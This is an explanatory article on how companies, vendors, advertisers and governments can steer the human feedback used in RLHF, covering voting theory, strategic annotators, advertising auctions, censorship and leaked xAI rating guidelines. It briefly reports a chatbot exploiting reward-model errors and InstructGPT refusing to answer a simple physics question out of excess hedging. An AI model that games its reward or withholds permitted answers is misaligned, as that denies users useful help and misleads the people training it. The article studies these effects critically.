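# How companies and governments shape the human feedback used to train AI

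## How human feedback trains a model, and who can steer it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude apply it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from very large collections of writing. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 at this stage. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. The later stages of training, which include RLHF and are together known as post-training, turn such a model into an assistant that answers the question and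 stops.

The judgements come mostly from annotators, people whom companies pay to write, rate or rank answers. Companies also call them raters, labelers or tutors. Usually, an annotator reads a prompt and two or more answers, then marks which answer is best. The records of these choices are called preference data. Annotators rarely judge by their own taste alone. Other people recruit them, pick the prompts, write the rules for judging and decide which judgements to keep. Each of those decisions can change how the finished chatbot answers a question about abortion, a border dispute or the company that built it. Companies make most of these decisions, but governments can influence them through law, technical standards and purchasing.

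### From two answers to a trained model

The standard procedure dates from 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the process. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to imitate them, which produced a model that could follow instructions. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine model-generated answers.

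In the next stage the chatbot would be writing fresh answers that no contractor had ranked, so the researchers needed a stand-in for the contractors. They fitted a reward model: a second language model, altered so that it returns a single number for any prompt and answer. The number predicts how much annotators would like the answer. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects it to their choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for answers A and B, then

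P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all the recorded comparisons.

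The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises the chatbot more the further it drifts from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A chatbot trained too hard on the scores learns to exploit the reward model's errors. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, and its contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

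### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks whether a government handled a protest well. Answer X criticises the government and answer Y stays neutral. A hundred annotators compare the two, and 70 choose X. The reward model fits these choices best when its predicted probability that X is preferred equals the observed share, 0.70, which puts the reward gap at ln(70/30) = 0.85 in favour of X. The developer then tells annotators to prefer the neutral answer on political topics, and 30 of those who had chosen X switch to Y. With 40 now choosing X and 60 choosing Y, the gap becomes ln(40/60) = −0.41, and training pushes the chatbot away from the critical answer, even though no annotator has changed their opinion of the government. Only 21 annotators needed to switch for the gap to become negative.

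How far the chatbot moves depends on the strength of the penalty, usually written β. In theory, ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the chatbot's original odds of writing X rather than Y by e^(gap/β). With β at 1, the odds of X rise by a factor of 2.3 before the new rule and fall by a third after it. With β at 0.1, the same votes raise the odds nearly 5,000-fold before the rule and cut them to about one fifty-eighth after it. A weak penalty can therefore make the chatbot give one answer almost every time, even when the panel was divided. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

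In practice, OpenAI saved money by having most comparisons labelled by one contractor each, rather than by a panel of a hundred. A reward model therefore learns from single votes on many similar prompts and generalises across them. A rule about political topics still has the same effect, because it shifts the votes on every prompt of that kind.

Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. The developer instead calculates the reward gap between two answers from how far training has raised the chatbot's odds of giving one over the other, and puts that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula. This lets the developer train the chatbot directly on the recorded pairs. Because the method uses the same votes, whoever shaped them has the same effect on the chatbot.

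AI feedback makes a larger change by replacing the annotator with a model. In the best-known version, which the AI company Anthropic calls constitutional AI, people write a list of principles. A model receives a prompt, two answers and one or more of the principles, and picks the answer that fits better. Its choices are used as training labels, just as a person's would be. Rewriting a principle can change all of the labels at once, without the need to persuade or replace annotators.

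### Where someone else can decide the outcome

OpenAI's 2022 paper still stands out for how much it discloses about who decided what. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the field. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

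A company can first steer feedback by choosing who gives it. OpenAI selected its contractors partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and their choices had to match the researchers' roughly 75% of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a clear selection effect. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited a second group without the screening test, and its members also much preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. This suggests that the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of the original 40 contractors, but it is weaker evidence about hiring in general because the second group came from the same vendors.

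The choice of prompts and answers limits what annotators can express. Four-fifths of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model came from customers trying out OpenAI's test interface. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. About 96% of the data, possibly more, was in English. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong. If neither of two answers criticises a company, an annotator choosing between them cannot reward criticism of it.

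Annotators also apply written rules, called rating guidelines. OpenAI had its contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The finished model, InstructGPT, followed most instructions even where harm could result, which the researchers named as perhaps its greatest limitation. They also suspected that the model hedged too much because they had asked contractors to reward "epistemic humility". When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers did not test their suspicion by retraining the model without the rule. A year later, Casper and colleagues could find no public research on the effect of different instructions. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement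 Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) questioned whether professional annotators follow the instructions at all, or their own values. Developers keep most guidelines private, though some have leaked to journalists.

Disagreement among contractors gives the developer another way to steer the model. Any two InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so on more than a quarter of them, a different contractor would have given a different result. Contractors asked about hard cases in a shared chat room, where the researchers answered. Most comparisons went to only one contractor, so most disagreements were never noticed. A developer that collects several votes still has to choose whether to follow the majority, decide the case itself, or give some people's votes more weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the votes of a minority group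 when the text mainly affects that group.

After annotators finish, someone decides which of their judgements to keep. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks in which data arrive in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. A buyer who defines quality as agreement with the guidelines will discard careful judgements that depart from them as well as careless ones. Developers also decide how much each judgement counts, which is harder to notice. In Anthropic's early work, annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the training reduced this to a win or loss, so a strong preference counted no more than a slight one. Lambert and colleagues also ask whether judgements about health care should carry the same weight as judgements about food. If the developer does nothing, they carry the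 same weight by default.

### Who has an interest in the result

Developers hold most of these powers directly. They want a product that people like and keep using, and to avoid answers that bring lawsuits or bad press. Lambert thinks RLHF across the industry now serves more to capture users' interest than to make models safe. He notes that the methods companies use to give a model its personality can instil any trait, good or bad.

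Annotation vendors, of which Scale AI is among the best known, recruit and manage annotators for developers. Vendors want repeat business. Lambert reports that they discount the first batches to keep training teams coming back, and that they serve customers with large budgets or famous names first. They therefore have good reason to deliver labels that match the customer's guidelines and little reason to report that their annotators find the guidelines wrong. Pay can also discourage annotators from questioning the guidelines. Casper and colleagues observe that many are paid per example, which rewards speed.

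Business customers pay to build the model into their own products, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use those products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. If a chatbot carries advertising, advertisers also benefit from holding users' attention, and presumably from answers that favor their products. Both groups can influence the feedback without contacting annotators if the developer has their interests in mind when it writes the guidelines.

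Owners and major investors appoint or influence the people who run the developer. An owner with political views or other companies to protect may care about answers that make no difference to sales. Regulators want models to obey the law, and some also prescribe how annotation should work, as China does in a national standard. A government can also influence a model without passing a law, by buying AI services under a contract that depends on how the model answers. The developer may find it cheaper to change one model for everybody than to maintain a separate version for the state.

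### Four routes to the same answer

If a chatbot never criticises its owner, annotators may have marked such criticism down, or the pretraining text may have contained little of it. The developer may have included an instruction against it in the system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation and that users often cannot see. Or the chatbot may have searched the web and repeated what it found, in which case whoever wrote or ranked the pages influenced the answer.

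These routes differ in how much work and time they take. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and Lambert mentions that developers use such prompts to patch behaviour. Changing preference data requires new labels and another round of training. Changing the pretraining text means starting almost from scratch. One route can also affect another. A developer usually builds the reward model from a pretrained language model, so biases in the pretraining text may also affect the reward model's scores. Lambert and colleagues therefore question the assumption that a reward model contains only the preferences that annotators supplied.

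An outsider can sometimes tell the routes apart. If a model's files are public, a researcher can switch off web search, remove the system prompt and compare the pretrained version with the finished one. If the silence about the owner appears only in the finished version, post-training caused it, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cause was preference data or the example answers that the model learned to imitate. Outsiders usually cannot run this comparison on a closed product, and a strange answer on its own is poor evidence that anyone interfered with the feedback.

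### How much human feedback remains in 2026

Human preference data played a much larger part in training InstructGPT than it does in training current models. For mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on automatically checked rewards. A program compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. People still choose the problems, but their preferences don't affect the score. These methods have taken a growing share of the computing power used in post-training, though developers still use preference data as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 reasoning model mainly on checkable problems, then used reward models for general preferences in the last stage.

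No program can check whether an answer about a protest is fair, or whether a refusal was right. For these judgements, the alternative to human feedback is AI feedback. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent. He considers human data noisy but low in bias. AI judgements are consistent, but any slant they have runs through all the data.

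Developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria against which a model grades each answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in post-training where automatic checking is impossible. Developers can combine the two. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model to write a rubric for each research question. General rubrics written by people predicted human preferences hardly better than chance, while the trained rubric writer did considerably better. Its main training signal was human preference data, so in a system of this kind a modest number of human votes can shape many automatic grades.

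Lambert concludes that cheaper substitutes have clearly not replaced human data, and that many in the industry regard it as a major technical advantage. He also says the exact balance between the two in the latest models is unknown, so any figure for the human share would be a guess. The share may be zero for some purposes. In an interview Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell of Anthropic described working on Claude's character using what she called constitutional AI "without any human data". She wrote out traits the model should have, and the model then generated questions, answered them and ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the traits.

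## Theory: whom annotators speak for, and how far one party can move the result

Whether a developer does wrong by overruling its annotators depends on why it hired them. Rating guidelines that override annotators' opinions are part of the job if the developer hired them to apply its own policy to more answers than its staff could read, but they distort the result if it wanted to find out what people think. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. Coyne finds all three in the research literature, often with no statement of which one the developers had in mind.

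### What annotators are there to do

On the extension model, an annotator stands in for a developer who has no time to judge every answer. The correct label is the one the developer would have given, so the company has reason to recruit people who agree with it, check their work against labels written by its staff, and treat disagreement as noise.

On the evidence model, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't already know. To learn a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, the developer needs annotators with the right expertise, and agreement among them is a good sign. To learn a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive, the developer needs a representative sample and should expect disagreement. If 60% of annotators object to the word, the developer should record 60% rather than "yes".

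On the authority model, annotators' choices bind the developer because of who the annotators are, even if the developer disagrees with those choices. Coyne compares annotators with this authority to a "mini-legislature". He finds it implausible that a lone annotator has such authority, but a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer consents to follow its decisions.

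A company rule that overrides the annotators is proper under the extension model, because they had no separate say. Under the evidence model it distorts the data, unless the company has better information. A company that has checked a dose with a pharmacist can correct an annotator who got it wrong, but a rule adopted to avoid bad press has no bearing on whether the dose is safe. Under the authority model even a wise rule is a distortion, because the decision belonged to someone else. Coyne still allows the developer to choose which values to ask about and how to count the votes, as long as it doesn't interfere after that, much as governments leave independent agencies to make their own decisions. This gives the developer a lot of power, since the method of counting can decide the outcome by itself.

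OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and their screening test for contractors fits that aim. Anthropic's early work, also from 2022, was closer to evidence. Anthropic mostly let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. But it also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the annotators' judgement with the researchers' own.

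Unclear instructions can mix the roles unintentionally. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor could reasonably wonder whether that meant harmless under company policy, in their own judgment or by the community's standards. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree, though he has not tested this. He is more worried about developers who describe their annotators as independent experts or representatives while still filtering and overruling them. The public may then blame the annotators for the company's decisions.

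### One political prompt

Coyne gives the example of a chatbot asked who won the 2020 US presidential election. The chatbot can correctly answer that Joe Biden won, or it can decline to discuss elections. Suppose the developer's guidelines require annotators always to prefer the refusal.

If annotators serve as an extension of the company, the rule is unobjectionable, because the company has decided that its product won't discuss elections and the annotators are applying that policy. If they provide evidence about facts, the rule does damage, because it trains the chatbot away from a true answer that most annotators could have confirmed. If the developer wanted evidence about public opinion instead, the rule produces unanimous ratings in favor of refusal, whatever people actually think.

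Coyne recommends the authority model for this prompt. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks a chatbot's refusal to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy that the public should help settle. On this view, the company's rule takes that decision away from the people entitled to make it.

A representative sample of Americans would include people who believe that Donald Trump won. If they were in the majority, the developer might have to train the chatbot to agree with them. Coyne says that annotators' discretion need not be unlimited, but his broader recommendation, that developers split annotation into separate questions and choose a model for each, addresses the problem better. Developers could then rely on experts and official records to establish who won, and let a representative panel decide whether the chatbot should answer questions about elections at all.

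Coyne also answers a possible objection, that annotators who say which of two answers is more harmful are reporting a belief, not exercising authority. He replies that many prompts are so open-ended that the annotator is really making a decision, especially when asked simply which answer they prefer. Companies can also argue that they have a stake of their own, since a chatbot's answers affect their reputation. Coyne accepts this argument for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited. He thinks extension also has an advantage beyond style, because it is clear who is responsible for harm if the developer decides everything.

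The authority model is hardest to reconcile with how companies employ annotators. An independent agency usually has some legal protection from the government that created it, but a developer can discard annotators' labels or end their contract. Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly agree to be bound, and that few annotation datasets are properly representative. When a chatbot is sold worldwide, there is also no obvious public for annotators to represent. An American panel has some claim to decide how the chatbot should discuss an American election, but much less claim to decide how it should describe Kashmir.

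Even a developer that only wants accurate answers has a reason to hire annotators who think differently from one another. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that people in different social positions notice different errors, so members of a uniform group will miss the same ones. They add that individual annotators needn't be balanced, because the interaction of many distinct views can produce balance. Whether it does depends on how training combines the annotators' votes.

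### How a reward model counts a divided vote

A standard reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but not the identity of the person who judged the answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not in the reward model's input. They prove that a single reward model fitted to such data ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

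With three answers, the Borda count gives an answer two points each time a voter ranks it first, one point for second place and none for last. This is equivalent to ranking answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival. Developers who fit the Bradley-Terry formula get the same ranking because, at the best fit, the total number of wins the formula predicts for each answer equals the answer's actual total. An answer with more total wins therefore receives a higher reward, regardless of which opponents it beat.

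Take the earlier prompt about a government's handling of a protest, this time with a third possible answer. Answer A criticises the government, B summarises events neutrally, and C refuses to answer. Of 100 annotators, 51 rank A over B over C. The other 49 rank B over C over A, since they would rather have no answer than a critical one. The points are:

- A: 51 × 2 + 49 × 0 = 102
- B: 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149
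- C: 51 × 0 + 49 × 1 = 49

Although 51 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B, B wins if all three pairs appear equally often. The best-fitting reward for B is then about 0.71 higher than the reward for A. That gap implies that 67% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 49% do. If C is never shown, A beats B by 51 to 49 and receives the higher reward. Whoever chooses which answers annotators see can therefore determine whether A or B wins, without any change in the annotators' preferences.

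The person choosing the answers does not need to show C often. If C appears equally often against A and B, B overtakes A once about 8% of all comparisons include C. The method also works against larger majorities. If the three pairs appear equally often and the two groups keep the same rankings, B still wins when 66 of the 100 annotators prefer A, and A needs 67 to win.

A developer could produce this effect by accident. The answers that annotators compare usually come from the chatbot itself, so if it already refuses often, annotators will see more refusals. They will prefer neutral answers to many of these refusals, and training will reward the neutral answers even if most annotators would have preferred critical ones.

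The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice, developers collect a limited number of votes, the chatbot produces some answers far more often than others, and the reward model generalises from one prompt to the next. The exact totals in the example therefore don't carry over to a commercial system, but an answer's reward still depends on which answers it is compared with, as well as on its own merits.

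Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a single reward model learns from conflicting instructions. They used preference data published by Anthropic, in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The model trained only on helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, the model trained only on harmlessness data 4%, and the model trained on both 25%. The mixture of instructions affected the scores in this experiment, which used real annotations, but the experiment did not directly test the Borda result. The researchers checked that result in a simulation with artificial preferences.

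Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoys those users but may determine whether poorer users can afford to go. If 80 users each lose one unit of benefit from seeing it and 20 each gain 50, the group gains 920 units, but the vote is 80 to 20 against showing it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

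Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range indicates that a hidden factor, such as a split among annotators, is affecting the votes. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, one version preferred the harmful answer to 13% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25% for the ordinary model, but it was slightly less accurate on helpfulness. Someone still has to decide whether a split vote should count against an answer. A developer that scored political answers this way would penalise whatever people disagree about, which would presumably make the chatbot blander.

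### Annotators who misreport their preferences

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie about their preferences. In the protest example, the 51 who favour criticism could rank the refusal (C) above the neutral answer (B), although they like refusals least. If 48 of them did so, the critical answer (A) would win with 102 points, against 101 for B and 97 for C. Annotators working alone would struggle to organise this, but an annotation vendor, or a developer writing guidelines, could do it with one instruction.

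Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who care about the finished model and misreport their preferences to influence it. In one of their examples, put here in everyday terms, one annotator cares only about brevity and the other only about accuracy. Answer a scores ½ on both, while answer b scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on accuracy. If both annotators are honest, the system picks a, whose total value is 1 against ¾ for b. The first annotator then pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like brevity. Their reported value for a drops to 0, so a's total falls to ½ and the system picks b. The first annotator's actual benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

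A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that several existing methods are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, ruin the result for almost everyone by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

The researchers prove that, with k annotators, any method that prevents this (a "strategyproof" method) will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or a fifth with five annotators. The proof relies on Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that a voting rule immune to lying must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter can be terrible for all the others, and the two fixed options may both be bad.

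This trade-off is less severe if the developer can make further assumptions about the choices available. Suppose five groups want different levels of bluntness, with ideal points of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a numerical scale. The mean is 5. If the last group reports 10 instead of 8, the mean moves to 5.4, closer to what that group wants. If the scale allowed it to report 23, the mean would be exactly 8. The median stays at 5 in either case. The group could only move the median by reporting a number below 5, which would push the result further from its ideal.

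Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this idea with a method that estimates each annotator's preferences separately. For each feature of an answer, it takes the median of these estimates, allowing cautiously for errors in them. An annotator can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each annotator labels more data. With enough annotators and enough data from each, the result also approaches the best one for the group.

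The guarantee depends on conditions that commercial annotation rarely meets. Each annotator's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features. The developer must be able to adjust those features independently, though in practice blunter answers are often more offensive too. The developer must also keep each annotator's votes separate, whereas standard RLHF pools them. And the annotators must represent the public. The model also assumes that annotators care how the chatbot turns out. Someone who labels answers for an hourly wage and never uses the product may have little reason to lie, but also little reason to judge carefully.

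The median gives no protection against a party that controls most of the groups. If one company hires the groups at 5, 6 and 8 and instructs all three to report 8, the mean rises from 5 to 6, while the median rises to 8. Strategyproof methods remove an annotator's own incentive to lie, but they do not constrain the developer who recruits the annotators and writes their instructions.

### Paying to change the answer

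Economists and computer scientists have also worked out how a company could sell influence over a chatbot's answers. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Google Research, proposes an auction that runs as the text is written. Each advertiser submits a bid and a language model that writes the copy it would like. For every token (a word or part of a word), the system blends the probabilities from the advertisers' models. In the simplest version, an advertiser's weight is its share of the total bids.

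Their example has two fictitious companies, Maui Airlines and Stingray Resort. Suppose the airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1. If the airline's model gives "fly" a 60% chance of being the next word and the resort's gives it 10%, the blend gives it 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. In the researchers' demonstration, changing the bids shifted the text smoothly from favouring one company to favouring the other, with a joint advertisement in between.

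The design relies on advertisers submitting models that honestly reflect what they want. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out that advertisers can easily manipulate the design by submitting models that don't. An advertiser could also pay for a whole sentence leading up to its brand name and then lose the bidding for the name itself.

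Soumalias and colleagues start instead from the mathematics of RLHF. They keep the penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot, but replace the reward from human feedback with the sum of the advertisers' rewards. The formula for the ideal chatbot is the same as in ordinary RLHF, but the chatbot now serves the advertisers. If an answer that mentions a brand earns a total reward 2 higher than one that doesn't, and the penalty has a strength of 1, the odds of the chatbot choosing the first answer over the second rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

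In one system, the chatbot drafts several answers, each advertiser scores them, and a weighted lottery picks one. A payment rule makes honest scoring each advertiser's best strategy. This doesn't contradict the result about strategyproof methods, which concerns methods without payments. Charging people for influence can remove the gain from lying, but it gives the most influence to the people with the most money.

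The researchers tested the system on 50 queries with invented advertisers, using a small version of Meta's Llama 2. With 20 drafts per query, the results came close to the theoretical ideal. The brands appeared in the answers only when the model writing the drafts had descriptions of the advertisers. The system treats an answer as useful if it stays close to what the original chatbot would have written, which is a weak substitute for asking users.

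Both auctions operate after training and do not change the preference data. *LLM-Auction* (2025) describes a design that moves the bidding into training. A predictor estimates how well each candidate answer would perform as advertising, and the system combines this estimate with the bids to produce a reward. The chatbot then learns from the resulting preferences through direct preference optimisation. These preferences reflect advertisers' interests instead of the human judgements used in ordinary RLHF.

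These are only designs and don't show how advertising works in actual chatbots, but they do show how few limits the extension model places on a developer. Under that model, the correct label is whatever the developer wants, so if the developer wants to please advertisers, annotators who reward product placement are doing their job properly.

### The same methods in the hands of a censor

States can use these methods too. In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that techniques for making models follow human values work equally well for any values. A method that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. With RLHF, they say, a developer can promote its own interests by choosing sympathetic annotators, briefing them carefully and curating the preference data. They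 add that AI feedback makes this even easier.

All training suppresses some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety work. They count training as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. The second test covers much normal commercial practice, because any developer's private guidelines may contain a rule that mainly protects the company.

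The best reply is that censors have easier tools. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban a model, and they rate system prompts as easier and cheaper to change than a model's preferences. Elon Musk's changes to Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, which they cite as an example, apparently went through the system prompt. Their evidence on post-training comes from China and concerns political guidelines and sets of questions that models must refuse. Their account of annotators describes what the method allows and fits the voting results, but they document no case in which a government or an owner picked annotators for their politics.

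A weakness of the reply is that cruder tools are easier to notice. A government ban on a chatbot is public. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. An answer shaped by preference data gives no such visible sign. The influence of that data also persists when someone else downloads the model and runs it without the original filters, although further training can remove it.

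Legal protection is uneven too. Ball and Hackemann think the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but might protect an owner who slants the model voluntarily. They don't want alignment research to stop, because badly trained chatbots also hurt people. They call for developers to disclose their training methods to independent auditors, for tests that work without a company's cooperation, and for enough competition that users can switch. But switching won't help if competing models all leave out the same answers. This could happen if developers that want to sell in a country with strict censorship find it cheaper to apply that country's rules to all their users.

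## What company documents tell annotators to prefer

Journalists have described leaked guidelines from OpenAI, the chatbot developer xAI, the annotation vendor Surge AI, and a contractor working for Apple. These documents are the most direct evidence of what companies ask annotators to prefer, but they don't establish that annotators complied or that a model changed. One contractor admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Even when annotators comply, the developer may discard their labels or outweigh them with other data.

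A leaked file may not be authentic either. Ticong reported in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (2025) that Scale AI left training materials for three clients in Google Docs that anyone could open. Some of the files were also editable, so they might contain a stranger's changes. The evidence of authenticity is stronger for the four cases here. xAI employees discussed the company's documents with reporters, and Surge AI acknowledged that its document was genuine. Apple and its contractor disputed what their revisions meant, and OpenAI answered questions about its reviewers without denying that they existed.

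Journalists' choice of what to quote is harder to correct for. Surge AI's guidelines were 83 pages long, and journalists quoted fewer than a dozen of the rules, presumably the most striking ones.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

OpenAI itself published its instructions to annotators in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, along with some facts about the people who followed them. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI found them through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Of the nineteen who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three-quarters were under 35.

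For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Contractors could use their own taste, but only within a role OpenAI had chosen, so a contractor in Manila had to imagine being the customer of an American software company.

The researchers therefore said the model had learned the preferences of several groups, including the contractors, the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They said they were not claiming that any of these groups was the right source. The later documents contain far more specific instructions, and outsiders know much less about the people who received them.

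### xAI's instructions on "woke ideology"

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, calls its annotators tutors. For Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, reporters reviewed internal documents and spoke to seven current and former employees. New tutors had to read a training document with ten principles for rating the answers of Grok, the company's chatbot. They included "be unbiased", "do not follow popular narratives uncritically" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge".

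Few people would object to those principles, but the rest of the document was more pointed. xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It defined wokeness as awareness of important social issues, especially racial and social justice, and warned that it "has become a breeding ground for bias". Grok was to avoid certain topics unless prompted, including what xAI called "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, and activism on politics and climate.

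This rule still allowed Grok to answer a direct question about antisemitism, but it mattered more when a user asked about something else. If someone asks why two neighbourhoods in an American city differ in wealth, a historian might mention racial discrimination in mortgage lending. A tutor applying the rule strictly could mark Grok down for giving the same answer, even though the information is relevant and true.

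xAI also gave tutors sample answers, and marked each one as "a shining example" to follow or as a breach of the company's principles. Any question about whether racism can affect white people should get "a hard yes", and an answer about the impact of racism on marginalised groups was a violation. For a question about the US "border crisis", xAI wanted more context on public criticism of the government's efforts. Another sample question asked whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would cause more harm. The approved answer accepted that misgendering can be hurtful but explained that the scale of harm was very different. Such questions had become a litmus test for some critics of chatbots, including the investor Marc Andreessen. A similar example appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet on the US order requiring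 ideological neutrality in AI that federal agencies buy.

In another example, a user asked Grok for its opinion of "Disney's diversity quota". Grok replied that the quota "could be beneficial in creating meaningful representation", and xAI cited the reply as an example of "manipulative tactics". The company objected that Grok had discussed characters and storytelling when the question was about Disney's workforce, and that it had claimed to have no personal opinions while expressing one. Both criticisms are fair, and a careful editor of any politics might make them, but the choice of example still taught tutors what kind of answer to be suspicious of.

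Sample answers like these probably guided tutors more than the principles did. xAI told tutors that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but also that it should not claim both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". A CBS News explainer highlighted both instructions. To follow both, a tutor has to know which disputes have two reasonable sides, and the examples indicate which ones xAI thought did.

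Four workers told Business Insider that xAI's training methods appeared to heavily favour right-wing beliefs. One described the aim as a "MAGA version of ChatGPT" and thought the tutors' own training was meant to filter out people with more left-leaning beliefs. Another worker, who had experience elsewhere in the industry, called the focus on politics "just very normal work". Both accounts could be true, because developers may routinely write political guidelines even if xAI's had an unusual slant.

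The published examples partly support the four workers. Both answers that Business Insider identifies as violations lean left. Determining whether xAI was equally strict with the right would require checking the remaining examples for right-leaning answers marked as violations. xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

Late in 2024, xAI also started a project on what it called "political neutrality". Workers wrote prompts to challenge Grok on issues such as feminism, socialism and gender identity, then adjusted its answers. xAI wanted them to watch for creeping political correctness, including unprompted use of terms like LGBTQ+, and to make Grok more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. The workers influenced the result both by choosing the prompts and by correcting the answers. If they wrote prompts only about causes associated with the left,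 Grok would get little correction in the other direction.

For xAI's image project, Aurora, tutors looked at eight images per prompt and picked at least two of the best matches. Four of the ten images that xAI supplied as examples were explicitly political, including one of the financier George Soros in hell and one of cats with Trump 2024 signs. Tutors said they were told that the images they judged came from requests by users on X, Musk's social network, so users may have introduced much of the politics. Since tutors were also told to choose images that matched the prompt, the project is weak evidence that xAI asked them to favour Trump.

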